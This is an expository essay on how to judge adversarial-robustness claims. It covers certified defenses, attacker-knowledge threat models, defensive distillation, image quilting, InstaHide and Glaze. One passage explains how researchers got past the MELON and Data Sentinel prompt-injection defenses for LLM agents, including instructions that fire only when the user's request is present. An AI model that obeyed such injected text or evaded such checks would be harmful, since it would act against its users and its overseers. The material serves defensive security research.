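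These guarantees tend to be modest. CROWN-IBP, a leading interval method in 2019, correctly classified and certified about 28% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255, while adversarial training had an estimated accuracy of 45.8%. Accuracy under attack is at least 28% for the CROWN-IBP model and at most 45.8% for the adversarially trained one, so these figures don't show which model is more robust.

A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, only that nearby pictures get the same one. The program that always answers "frog" could honestly certify every picture at any radius. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, exploited this gap with the Shadow Attack, which makes a change δ larger than the certified radius but hard to notice. It maximizes

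L(θ, x + δ) − λ₁C(δ) − λ₂TV(δ) − λ₃D(δ)

The first term rewards a wrong answer and, in the attack, a strong certificate for that answer. C penalizes a change in the overall color balance, TV penalizes abrupt differences between neighboring pixels, and D penalizes changing red, green and blue by different amounts. The λs set the weight of each penalty. The resulting perturbation is usually a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas.

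Against randomized smoothing, Ghiasi and colleagues averaged the first term of the attack's objective over hundreds of noisy copies of each picture, so that nearly all the copies would get the same wrong label. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the attacked pictures had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for unmodified ones, which made the wrong labels look more trustworthy than the right ones. But on ImageNet with the same noise, the attacked pictures averaged 0.38 and the unmodified ones 0.61, though the attack tried only ten of the possible wrong labels to limit computation. Against CROWN-IBP at 8/255, about 33% of attacked pictures got a wrong label with a certificate, which was more than the share of unmodified pictures that got a correct label with one.

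Despite their title, Ghiasi and colleagues say that the certificates remain technically correct. The attack therefore does not break the certified claim, but it does break a system whose operator takes a certificate as a sign that nobody has tampered with the picture. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) makes the same point and adds that certificates can help the attacker. A certificate gives a distance within which no search can succeed, and an attack that used this distance found smaller successful changes than comparable attacks 74% more often.

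An attack that succeeds inside the certified radius would break the defense. The proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and a rounding error can change the label near the edge of the radius or make the calculated radius slightly too large. Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that an attacker can search for such cases systematically and find misclassified pictures that a verifier had ruled out. This refutes the guarantee for the program as it runs. The theorem is still true, and an implementation that allows for rounding can restore the guarantee, usually with a slightly smaller radius.

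### Do small budgets describe real attackers?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody could notice, and found none. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the video or film a television screen, because viewers who want to see the match will put up with the distortion. A spammer writes the message from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. More than fifty papers had nevertheless tested defenses against an attacker who receives a random picture and may change it only slightly.

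They also describe the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified pictures until the model makes a mistake. Adversarial training makes this attack more effective. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassifies 12.7% of clean pictures, compared with 4.8% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how often attacks happen. Under the 20-step PGD attack, the ordinary network keeps 3.5% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 45.8%. If a share q of all inputs are attacks of this kind, and all errors cost the same, the trained network does better when

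42.3q > 7.9(1 − q)

which means when q is above about 16%. Few services face so many attacks, though a single successful attack may cost far more than an ordinary mistake. Goodfellow, one of the paper's own authors, dissents in a separate subsection from its treatment of test error. He argues that it also matters how easily an attacker can find an error and repeat it.

Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, accept that small-norm budgets are highly limited and don't match real threats, but argue that a model which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. This follows directly for an attacker who may alter a photograph in any way that preserves its subject, because that attacker may also alter each pixel by 8/255. The argument is weaker for someone who paints a road sign, because they can't control individual pixels in the camera's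 image.

Even where the argument works, a failure is more informative than a success. A break at 8/255 counts against the defense for nearly every use, but a defense that holds at 8/255 may still fail against a rotation or a line drawn across the picture. Gilmer and colleagues observe that the best ℓp defenses simply optimize for the chosen distance and don't seem to help against other threats. Tramèr and Boneh's results suggest that these defenses can sometimes make a model more vulnerable to those threats.

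The other argument for small budgets is that they make results comparable and refutable. Two researchers can check whether a change exceeds 8/255 without arguing about what people would notice, whereas checking whether it "preserves the subject" requires a human judge or a rule such as the one for MNIST backgrounds. Gilmer and colleagues grant that clear rules have helped research. Such a simple measurement is hard to replace when deciding whether a published claim is false, but it only supports comparisons between results that use the same distance metric. Carlini and colleagues warn that comparing a defense built for ℓ∞ with one built for ℓ0 is not meaningful.

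## White-box, grey-box and black-box access

A defense's claim depends on what the attacker may know, as well as on the perturbation budget, which limits what the attacker may do to an input. Most papers describe the attacker's knowledge with a single label. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and the defense, a black-box attacker learns only what queries return, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. Researchers disagree about exactly what white-box and black-box attackers know, so it is safer to ask about each piece of information separately.

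### What an attacker may know

| Item | What the attacker gains from it |
|---|---|
| Architecture (the type, size and order of the network's layers) | A template for building a similar model |
| Weights | With the architecture, exact gradients and unlimited private trials |
| Training data | The means to train a close copy |
| The defense's algorithm | A chance to design the attack around it |
| The defense's random values | An exact prediction of what each run will do. Someone who knows only their distribution has to average over many possible runs |
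| Query answers | With probabilities, a sign of whether each small change helped. A bare label shows only whether the attack has succeeded yet |

Hiding some information about a model from attackers gives little protection. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), by Papernot, McDaniel, Goodfellow and colleagues, describes an attacker who sees only the target model's labels. The attacker gets labels for a few pictures and trains a substitute model on them. The attacker then adds a copy of each picture, shifted in a direction that strongly changes the substitute's output, gets the target's labels for the new pictures, and retrains the substitute. The collection doubles every round, so starting with 100 pictures takes 800 queries in total after three rounds. Finally, the attacker uses the substitute's gradients, which are available, to make adversarial examples and sends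 them to the target.

Attacking through a substitute model works because pictures that fool one model often fool another trained for the same task. A digit classifier hosted by Amazon mislabeled 96.19% of such pictures at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 after 800 queries, though it also mislabeled about 8% of clean digits. The substitute doesn't need to have the target's architecture. In a test at a budget of 0.4, pictures made with a substitute that copied the target's architecture fooled the target 76% of the time, compared with between 43% and 66% for eight substitutes with other architectures.

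Papers also use the same label for attackers who know different things. In Athalye and colleagues' paper, a white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defense, but only the distribution of any random values. The 2024 study of diffusion purification gave its attacker full knowledge of the random choices, so it tested against a stronger white-box attacker.

The differences are larger for black-box attacks. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) trained their substitutes with the target's own architecture and training data, and they called these attacks black-box too. Nasr and colleagues distinguish two black-box settings for language models, depending on whether the attacker sees scores for the possible outputs or only the final text.

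| Work | Label | What the attacker has | What the attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | White-box | Architecture, weights, defense, distribution of the random values | The random values themselves |
| *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* | Black-box | Labels for chosen inputs | Architecture, weights, training data |
| Papernot and McDaniel (2017) | Black-box | Architecture, training data and, in half the tests, the defense's algorithm | Weights |
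| Nasr and colleagues | Black-box with logits | Scores for every class or token | Weights, gradients |
| Nasr and colleagues | Black-box, generation only | The final text or label | Weights, gradients, scores |

"Grey-box" is vaguer still. It can mean that the attacker has the weights but doesn't know about the defense, or that the attacker knows the defense but lacks the weights. These two attackers need quite different methods.

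### Which attacks refute which claims

Let K be the set of items that a claim allows the attacker to have, and A the set that an attack used. Let R(K) be the lowest accuracy that any attacker with the items in K could cause, with the data, budget and everything else held fixed. Then

if A ⊆ K, R(K) ≤ R(A)

because an attacker who knows more can always ignore the extra information. Suppose a paper claims 80% accuracy against white-box attackers, and a black-box attack on the same model lowers accuracy to 20%. The claim is false, since someone with the weights could have run the black-box attack as well.

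A white-box attack that reduces a defense's accuracy to 0% doesn't refute a claim limited to attackers who see only labels, because the attack uses information those attackers don't have. That is why Athalye and colleagues left ensemble adversarial training, which was presented as a defense only against black-box attacks, out of their ICLR 2018 study.

Two defenses from CVPR 2018, a computer vision conference, show why the items matter more than the label. Pixel deflection replaces some pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the picture. The high-level representation guided denoiser uses a trained network to remove the attacker's changes. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018), Athalye and Carlini attacked each defense together with its classifier and reduced accuracy to 0%. The defenses' own papers had mostly tested them on pictures made by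 an attacker who had the classifier's weights but took no account of the defense.

If "white-box" means that the attacker knows the defense as well as the classifier, the 0% results refute both papers' claims. If it means that the attacker knows the classifier but is unaware of the defense, the attacks fell outside the threat model. Carlini and colleagues, who include both researchers who ran the attacks, count them among those that exposed incorrect or incomplete evaluations. They also see no justification for testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defense, except as a bare minimum. Their view seems right for a published defense, since anyone can read how it works. But under the narrower reading, the attacks show that the claims were too weak to be useful rather than false.

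### When the attacker with less information does better

White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones. If a black-box attack does better, the white-box attack has missed errors that exist, often because the defense masks the gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* gives an example of this. The paper trained two digit classifiers on pictures attacked with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the full budget in a single step. It then attacked each classifier with the same method, once using the classifier's own gradients and once using those of a substitute model.

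| Budget in training | Budget of the attack | Success with the classifier's own gradients | Success through a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

In the first row, a researcher who ran only the direct attack would conclude that about one attempt in ten succeeds. But an attacker with the weights could also train a substitute, so the true white-box success rate is at least 38.54%. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* interprets the gap as gradient masking and concludes that training at the larger budget prevents the black-box attack.

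That second conclusion is too hopeful. Both attacks take a single step, and the MNIST network that Na and colleagues trained on single-step attacks did much worse against a multi-step attack. The 0.91% and 1.31% in the third row may just mean that two weak attacks failed.

A white-box attack can also do worse than a black-box one because of a coding mistake or too few steps, so that result alone doesn't prove gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues check for other signs, such as a single-step attack that beats a multi-step one, or random changes that fool the model where the gradient attack failed.

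The diagnosis is less reliable for language models. Nasr and colleagues attacked RPO, a defense that adds an optimized prompt to block jailbreaks. An attack that trained another language model to propose prompts succeeded 98% of the time, and a gradient attack succeeded 96%. A gap that small means little, but Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable in general. Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker can't take a tiny step in the direction of the gradient. A black-box attack may therefore do better even when the defense has no effect on the gradients.

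### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation failed against both white-box and black-box attacks. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced it in November 2015 in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They reported that it cut the success rate of a targeted attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

The method changes the network's last step, called the softmax, which turns a raw score zᵢ for each class, known as a logit, into a probability:

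pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses it to give every training picture a list of probabilities instead of a single label. The defender then trains a second network with the same architecture to reproduce these lists at the same temperature, and sets T back to 1 before using it.

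During training, the formula divides the second network's scores by 100, so the network has to learn scores about 100 times larger to produce confident answers. Once T returns to 1, the formula no longer shrinks them. If a wrong class previously trailed the right one by 5, it was e^(−5), or about 0.7%, as likely. With a gap of 500, it is about 10^(−217) times as likely. That is too small for the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use, so the computer rounds it to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too.

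Papernot and colleagues found that distillation reduced the gradients by a factor of as much as 10^30 and attributed its robustness to this. But a tiny gradient only means that a tiny change to the input barely changes the probabilities. A somewhat larger change, still within the allowed limit, can make another class's score the highest.

Their threat model covered both attackers with direct access to the network's parameters and attackers who could only query the network and build an imitation. They argued that skilled attackers could train such imitations because adversarial examples transfer. Either kind of attack could therefore refute the claim.

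### The white-box break

Carlini and Wagner published the white-box attack in July 2016, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They started from the attack in the original evaluation, which changes a few pixels at a time. That attack used the raw scores, where the gradient doesn't vanish, so a vanishing gradient couldn't explain why it failed. It failed because it treated score changes of the same size as equally important. Raising a very unlikely class from −100 to −90 has almost no effect on the probabilities, while lowering the leading class from 10 to 0 can change the answer. With scores 100 times larger, this mistake had a much greater effect.

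Carlini and Wagner divided the network's scores by T before the softmax, which made the probabilities and their gradients usable again. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. At T = 100, which the original paper had found hardest to attack, they made the network give their chosen wrong label on 96.4% of pictures. They changed 36 pixels on average, while the original attack had been allowed to change up to 112.

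The same attack succeeded on 86% of pictures on an ordinary network. The paper cautions that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because the attack had been adjusted to distilled networks. The result is still enough to show that distillation gave no useful advantage against this attacker.

Papernot and McDaniel, the inventors of defensive distillation, reported further evidence for it in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, dated 19 July 2016. They found that it also stopped the fast gradient sign method. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the attack's success rate fell from 88.03% on an ordinary network to below 1.5% on a distilled one. One would expect this result if the gradients were masked.

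Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, explained the result a month later. On a distilled network the gradient was usually zero. Even after they corrected for that, stepping along the gradient was only slightly better than stepping in a random direction, whereas on an ordinary network it was far better. They also introduced three stronger attacks, one each for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and all three succeeded on every picture. The table gives the average change that a targeted attack needed on MNIST.

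| Distance | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels changed) | 22.3 | 31.4 |
| ℓ2 | 1.51 | 1.84 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.14 | 0.34 |

Distillation did make the attacker's job harder, particularly under ℓ∞, where the average change of 0.34 is above the July report's budget of 0.3. The ℓ∞ claim still fails, because the changes varied widely from picture to picture, with a standard deviation of 0.25. On a scale from 0 to 1, that average and standard deviation are possible only if at least about a tenth of the pictures needed less than 0.3. The true success rate at that budget was therefore well above 1.5%, even for an attacker who insisted on one particular wrong label.

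### The date of the black-box break

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* also evades defensive distillation, training distilled digit classifiers and attacking them through substitutes. A substitute trained on a distilled classifier's labels doesn't inherit the classifier's enormous scores, so the substitute's gradients still point toward changes that fool the classifier.

The earliest break on record here is the white-box attack of July 2016, eight months after the defense was published. The black-box paper first appeared in February 2016, but that version set defenses aside, and the attack on distillation came in a revision. The July report by Papernot and McDaniel, who also worked on the black-box paper, doesn't mention that attack.

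Others date the break slightly later. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) says that people commonly credit Carlini and Wagner's stronger attacks, from August, as the first to overcome distillation. It also reports that a much simpler gradient-sign attack can overcome it.

Carlini and Wagner later added a black-box test. They made pictures that an undefended network misclassified with high confidence, and these also fooled the distilled network. They proposed requiring every new defense to show that it stops such transfers. The test is also useful for white-box claims because it doesn't depend on the defended model's gradients.

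### The extended version

In 2017 Papernot and McDaniel conceded that attackers could evade distillation in both ways, and they proposed a variant to fix this. It keeps the temperature at 1 throughout, so the scores don't grow. The first network classifies each training picture 20 times while randomly switching off some of its neurons, and the spread σ(x) of its scores measures how uncertain it is about the picture x. The second network has an additional "outlier" class and learns from labels that give

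- the correct class a probability of 1 − α · σ(x)/σmax
- the outlier class a probability of α · σ(x)/σmax

where σmax is the largest spread in the training set and α, set to 0.9, controls how strongly uncertainty counts. A picture unlike the training data should then end up in the outlier class. A further penalty in training is meant to handle very small changes.

On MNIST, the variant classified 97.28% of clean digits correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network. It correctly classified or flagged a large fraction of the images from two older attacks when the ℓ2 change was below 4. Carlini and Wagner's attack still succeeded in a range of settings.

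Papernot and McDaniel found that white-box and black-box attacks succeeded about equally often, which they took as a sign that the variant was less likely to mask its gradients. The original defense would have failed this test, so the result is some evidence in the variant's favor. But the success rates would also be similar if both attacks were poorly suited to the new design. The black-box tests were more demanding than most because they assumed an attacker with the right architecture and data, but they covered only MNIST, and Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary. The 2016 attacks targeted the original defense, so they don't settle whether the variant works.

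### Keeping the design secret

Defensive distillation was public from the start, but some defenses depend partly on the attacker not knowing how they work. MELON gives an idea of how much this secrecy can help. MELON protects AI agents (language models that can use tools such as email) from prompt injection. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral task. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from instructions hidden in the material it was reading, so MELON blocks it.

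Nasr and colleagues got past MELON in 76% of cases with an attack that took no account of its design, and in 95% with one that did. Secrecy made a real difference, since the share of attacks that MELON stopped fell from 24% to 5%, but the defense had already failed by most standards at 24%. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request. The hidden text can tell the agent to act only if that request is present, so the second run looks harmless.

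Data Sentinel, which Nasr and colleagues also defeated, relies on a secret phrase. It gives a separate detection model the untrusted text and tells it to ignore the text and repeat the phrase. If the detection model fails to repeat the phrase, the text has probably hijacked it, and the defense rejects the text. The defender can change the phrase at any time, like a password, but the attacker doesn't need to know it. The attacker only needs to write text that misleads the main model while still letting the detection model repeat whatever phrase it was given.

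Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design. They call this Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe if the enemy captures everything but the key. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle even to black-box claims. They think a defender may hide the weights and limit the queries but can't reasonably expect to keep the algorithm secret.

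Designs leak through publications, former employees and persistent experimentation, and a leaked design is harder to replace than a leaked key. Carlini and colleagues therefore accept a secret only if the defender can replace it efficiently and an attacker cannot learn anything about it by querying the system.

Random values drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector that the defender adds to every output fails the second, because an attacker who knows the original output can subtract it from the altered one to recover the vector. The honeypot defense's secret signature meets the first condition because the defender can keep changing it, but it is less clear that it meets the second.

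Weights make a poor secret key, even when nobody can extract them, because replacing them means retraining the model. Adversarial examples also transfer between models, so many of the old attacks would probably work on the new one. Some developers have released the weights of models with circuit breakers, and those weights are no longer secret.

### The access that real attackers have

There is a good argument for judging a deployed system under more realistic conditions than white-box access. A company with a spam filter wants to know how often spammers who lack the filter's weights will succeed, and a white-box test doesn't measure this. If the white-box attack is the best possible, the test gives a lower bound on robustness, and the filter may be much more robust against those spammers.

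Carlini and colleagues note that researchers usually let the attacker set the model's input values directly, but real attackers may not have this access either. Someone attacking a malware detector, for example, submits a program and may not know how the detector converts it into features.

Carlini and Wagner defend white-box testing partly on practical grounds, calling it a "conservative and realistic assumption" because an attacker without the weights can train a substitute and transfer the attack. The Amazon result supports this argument for simple digit classifiers, where 800 queries were enough. It is weaker evidence for a large model with a strict query limit, because training a useful substitute could take far more queries than the limit allows.

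A company can reasonably claim robustness against attackers who see only labels, provided that it states this limit and tests the claim with strong black-box attacks designed by people who know the defense. The test can withhold the weights because these attackers don't have them, but withholding the design would assume that no attacker ever learns how the system works. If attackers gain more access, for example because the company starts returning probabilities with each label or someone publishes the weights, the company will need to test the defense again, even though the model hasn't changed.

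## When authors reply that the attack is outside their threat model

After a successful attack, a defense's authors sometimes reply that the attacker knew or did more than their threat model allowed. This can be a good answer, since a defense against adversarial examples does not have to stop someone who plants a backdoor in the model. But it is a poor answer if the authors chose the threat model's conditions after seeing the attack.

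### The reply as an argument

Written out, the reply has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The paper claimed accuracy of at least r against every attacker who meets the conditions C.
2. This attacker did not meet C.
3. So the claim stands.

This reply shows only that this particular attack has not refuted the defense's claim. Another attack might refute it while staying within the threat model, and sometimes a small change to the original attack is enough. Suppose a defense claims to stop attackers who lack the model's weights, and someone beats it using the weights. If images made using a substitute model also fool the defense, the attacker never needed the weights. The best way to test the reply is therefore to rerun the attack within the threat model.

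Authors can fairly reply that an attack is outside their threat model if it violates a condition their paper stated before the attack. If they added the condition afterwards, they have made a new, narrower claim, and the attack still refutes the original one. It is usually easy to check whether an attack violates a perturbation budget, because anyone can measure the change to the input. Conditions on the attacker's knowledge are harder to check, because papers use labels such as "grey-box" for quite different attackers.

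Even if both premises are true, the paper may have attracted readers with a broader claim than its authors now defend. One can check by adding the condition to the paper's main claim. For instance, "stops 60% of attacks" becomes "stops 60% of attacks by people who don't know it is there". The second claim may be true, but it gives readers much less reason to use the defense.

### Image quilting and the uninformed attacker

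Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried five ways of altering a picture before classifying it. They preferred image quilting and total variance minimization, which keeps a random selection of pixels and fills in the rest as simply as possible. For quilting, they collected a million 5 × 5 pixel patches from ImageNet's training pictures. The defense rebuilds each incoming picture from these patches, so the result contains no pixels the attacker has altered. For each position, it chooses at random among the ten closest matches.

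Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the strongest version to 0.5%, with changes limited to a third of the smallest size that Guo and colleagues had considered, so the size of the changes was not in dispute. But the attack ran each picture through the real quilting process at every step, so the attacker had to know that process. Guo and colleagues said, in correspondence that Athalye and colleagues report in a footnote, that the defense may be stronger against an attacker without complete information about the exact quilting process.

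Parts of the paper support this reply. Its grey-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights but doesn't know about the defense, and the abstract says the best defense eliminates 60% of strong grey-box attacks. In a comparison with ensemble adversarial training, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the transformation secret works in their favor.

Other parts of the paper suggest a broader threat model. The introduction says the goal is transformations that still work when the attacker has information about the defense, and it criticizes other defenses for violating Kerckhoffs's principle. The paper later says that a complex and random transformation is hard to attack even for someone who knows both it and the network. It also describes cropping, total variance minimization and quilting as "fairly robust defenses in the white-box setting", although the experiment in question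 hid the transformation from the attacker. It leaves attacks designed specifically against its transformations to future work. The attack therefore refuted the broader claim that the defenses work against an attacker who knows about them, which the paper had argued for but not tested.

The narrow claim holds, but at least for quilting it is weaker than the abstract suggests. A network trained on quilted pictures classified 69.66% of clean pictures correctly, but only 30.51% under the most effective of four standard attacks, by attackers who did not know about the quilting. That is less than half its clean accuracy, so by the paper's own results quilting had already failed the half-of-clean threshold.

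The reply in the footnote describes a better-informed attacker than the paper's grey-box one. This attacker may know that the defense quilts pictures but lack some detail, such as which patches it uses. The patches would make a fairly good secret by the standards of Carlini and colleagues, because the defender can easily draw a new million and a user who sees only labels would struggle to recover them. But an attacker could cut a different million patches from the same public photographs and practice the attack on a copy of the defense that uses those. Many of the resulting pictures would probably also fool the real system, since the two collections would contain similar patches. Only an experiment could settle this, and the phrase "may be stronger" gives no figure that an experiment could refute.

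Guo and colleagues also told Athalye and colleagues that they had included cropping, JPEG compression and color-depth reduction only as baselines. If so, breaking those three methods doesn't count against the proposal. This reply is convincing for compression and color-depth reduction, which the paper calls weak, but less convincing for cropping, which the paper lists among its own defenses when comparing them with ensemble adversarial training. In that comparison, cropping kept more accuracy than quilting under all four attacks.

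Meta's web page for *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (2018) is dated 30 April 2018, about three months after Athalye and colleagues first released their attack. The abstract on the page still calls total variance minimization and quilting "very effective defenses in practice". Such pages usually copy the published abstract, so this is weak evidence of what Guo and colleagues thought by then. But someone who reads only that page will see the broad claim and miss the qualification, which is in a footnote in another paper.

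### A detector that was not meant as a defense

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, gave a different reply, that they had not been proposing a defense at all. Their measure, LID, describes how quickly the number of neighbors grows as one moves away from a point. They estimate it from the distances r₁, …, rₖ between an input and its k nearest neighbors in a sample of ordinary data:

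LID ≈ −1 / [ (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ/rₖ) ]

If most neighbors are almost as far away as the farthest one, the ratios are close to 1, their logarithms are close to 0, and the estimate is large. Ma and colleagues found larger values for attacked pictures than for clean ones, particularly in the network's deeper layers. They trained a detector on the values from every layer.

Ma and colleagues gave this reply in correspondence with Athalye and colleagues. Their paper likewise says that its main goal is to describe adversarial examples and that a pure defense would need stronger assumptions about the threat model. It also says that they tested standard attacks at their default settings, and it claims robustness only to the "normal low confidence" version of one of them. It leaves variations such as higher confidence to future work, and the attack that beat the detector used higher confidence.

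These qualifications fit the attack so closely that it matters when they were written. Athalye and colleagues cite private correspondence, not the paper, as the source of the disclaimer, which suggests that the version they first read did not state it plainly. If Ma and colleagues added the qualifications after seeing the attack, they were right to correct the paper, but the attack can't have violated conditions that the paper didn't yet state.

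Readers also had some reason to treat the detector as a defense. Ma and colleagues wrote in the abstract that it outperforms other detection methods by large margins, and they tested it against an attack that tried to fool the classifier and lower the LID score at the same time. That attack never succeeded, even though it could change the pictures without limit. Athalye and colleagues concluded that it had got stuck. It followed the distances to the current nearest neighbors, which are a poor guide because the neighbors change with the picture.

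If we accept the reply, there is no security claim left to refute. Athalye and colleagues more or less accept it, writing that the paper was not proposed as a defense "per se". But they also include it among the nine defenses they examine, and write that each one argues for high robustness to adaptive white-box attacks, which can't be true of a paper that proposed no defense.

The reply is a weaker defense of the paper's scientific claim. The high-confidence attacked pictures passed the detector almost as often as clean ones, so their LID values were evidently not unusual. Athalye and colleagues ask whether a large LID is a property of all adversarial examples or only a by-product of certain attacks. If the paper's purpose was to describe adversarial examples in general, the attack is evidence against its main finding.

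### InstaHide

*InstaHide*, which Huang, Song, Li and Arora presented at ICML in 2020, was meant to keep training data private. Several parties want to train a model together without showing each other their pictures, so each party encodes its pictures first. To encode a private picture x₁, InstaHide mixes it with a few others and flips signs at random:

z = s · (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₖxₖ)

The weights λ are random and add up to 1. The other pictures come from the private collection or a large public one. For each pixel, s is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The encoded pictures look like noise to a person, but a network trained on them loses little accuracy. Huang and colleagues argued that recovering the private pictures would mean solving a hard computational problem. They invited attacks by releasing 5,000 encodings of 100 private pictures.

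Within months, *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (Carlini, Deng and colleagues, 2020) presented a practical attack. Flipping a number's sign doesn't change its size, so the attacker can undo the flipping by taking absolute values, losing only the original signs. A trained network then predicts which encodings contain the same private picture, and the attacker solves for the picture that best fits all the encodings in a group. The recovered pictures were blurry but recognizable. The attack treated the public pictures as noise, so it didn't have to work out which ones had gone into each mixture. The hardness argument therefore didn't apply to it, just as the estimate by Xie and colleagues of the computation needed to attack random resizing didn't apply to the method the attacker used.

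Huang and colleagues, who proposed InstaHide, could fairly reply that part of the paper by Carlini and colleagues doesn't test their claim. Carlini and colleagues defined two models of attack. They proved that encodings like InstaHide's face basic limits under the more demanding standard of privacy, but Huang and colleagues had not promised to meet that standard. That reply doesn't answer the practical attack on InstaHide, which works in the weaker model. The attacker needs many encodings of each picture, and Huang and colleagues chose conditions that provide them. InstaHide makes new encodings as training continues, and the challenge supplied dozens for each picture.

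In 2021 InstaHide's four inventors and Samyak Gupta published *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, which tested InstaHide and two other defenses. In federated learning, participants keep their data and send only gradients, the proposed adjustments to the shared model. An eavesdropper must therefore reconstruct InstaHide's encodings from the gradients before undoing the encoding. The paper estimated the computation needed to recover a single picture through both steps. It concluded that the defenses it tested could stop the best attacks of the time with a small loss of accuracy.

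That is a reasonable claim, and the 2020 attack doesn't refute it, because that attack started from the encodings. But the challenge gave everyone the encodings, so it was based on a different claim. The new claim also depends on attacks from gradients remaining poor, whereas the original idea was that the encodings would be safe to reveal. A group that shares only gradients may still find InstaHide useful as an extra obstacle, but the 2020 attack shows that InstaHide won't protect the data of a group that sends its encodings to an outside company for training.

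### Glaze

Glaze is a free tool for artists who don't want image generators to copy their style. A mimic typically collects an artist's pictures and trains an existing generator further on them. Shan, Cryan and colleagues at the University of Chicago, some of whom had also developed the honeypot defense, released Glaze in 2023. Before an artist posts a picture x, Glaze looks for a small change δ that minimizes

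‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x_T)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

Φ is the part of a generator that turns a picture into numerical features, and x_T is the same picture redrawn in another style, such as Van Gogh's. The first term moves the altered picture's features closer to those of the redrawn one. LPIPS estimates how visible the change is to people, and the second term penalizes any visibility above a limit p. The generator then learns the wrong style. Shan and colleagues reported that Glaze disrupted mimicry more than 92% of the time under normal conditions and more than 85% of the time against adaptive countermeasures.

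In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr tested Glaze and two similar tools by cleaning the protected pictures before training on them. One method added noise and then ran the pictures through an ordinary upscaler, a program that enlarges pictures and sharpens their detail. Another used DiffPure, the purification defense for classifiers, to attack the tools. People compared the resulting imitations with imitations from models trained on unprotected art. Hönig and colleagues concluded that imitators could easily bypass all three tools.

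The Glaze team responded with version 2.1, which they said would better resist the new attack. They had also warned on their website that Glaze was not a permanent solution and that future techniques might overcome it. Like a condition in a threat model, this warning limits the claim to the techniques of the time. It was public well before the 2024 study, so the team did not invent it in response.

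But the study doesn't clearly fall outside the condition. DiffPure dates from 2022, before Glaze, and the upscaling method used existing tools that anyone could download. The claim of more than 85% also explicitly covered mimics who try countermeasures. The study therefore counts against that claim for the versions it tested. Upscaling doesn't count against the 92% figure, which assumed a mimic who does nothing to the pictures. Such a mimic would now be rather careless, and there will be fewer of them once someone builds the cleaning step into a popular program.

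Like any repaired defense, version 2.1 comes with a new claim that needs its own test. A repair also comes too late for pictures that mimics have already saved, because an artist can't update those copies the way a company can update a spam filter for everyone at once. For protection to last for years, a picture posted today has to withstand future tools, and the team itself warns that it can't guarantee Glaze will do this.

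### Who decides what is unrealistic?

Athalye and colleagues argue that a threat model should not contain unrealistic constraints, and that any convincing threat model lets the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and query the model. In their talk slides, they add that authors must assume the attacker has read the paper. The slides also describe two ways a defense can make progress, either by achieving higher accuracy under an existing threat model or by holding up under a more permissive one. Authors who answer an attack by narrowing their threat model do the reverse of the second.

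One objection is that this lets attackers choose the rules. Athalye and Carlini built their reputations partly by breaking defenses, and they also wrote much of the advice about which conditions count as realistic. An attacker who finds a condition inconvenient could call it unrealistic. InstaHide raises a similar concern, because the people who attacked the scheme also wrote the formal definitions of the privacy it should provide.

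Image researchers also apply the standard unevenly. As Gilmer and colleagues pointed out, hardly any real attacker has to keep every pixel within 8/255 of the original, yet Athalye and colleagues accept such limits. If unrealistic limits on attackers are bad, it's fair to ask why the pixel limit is acceptable when a secret transformation isn't.

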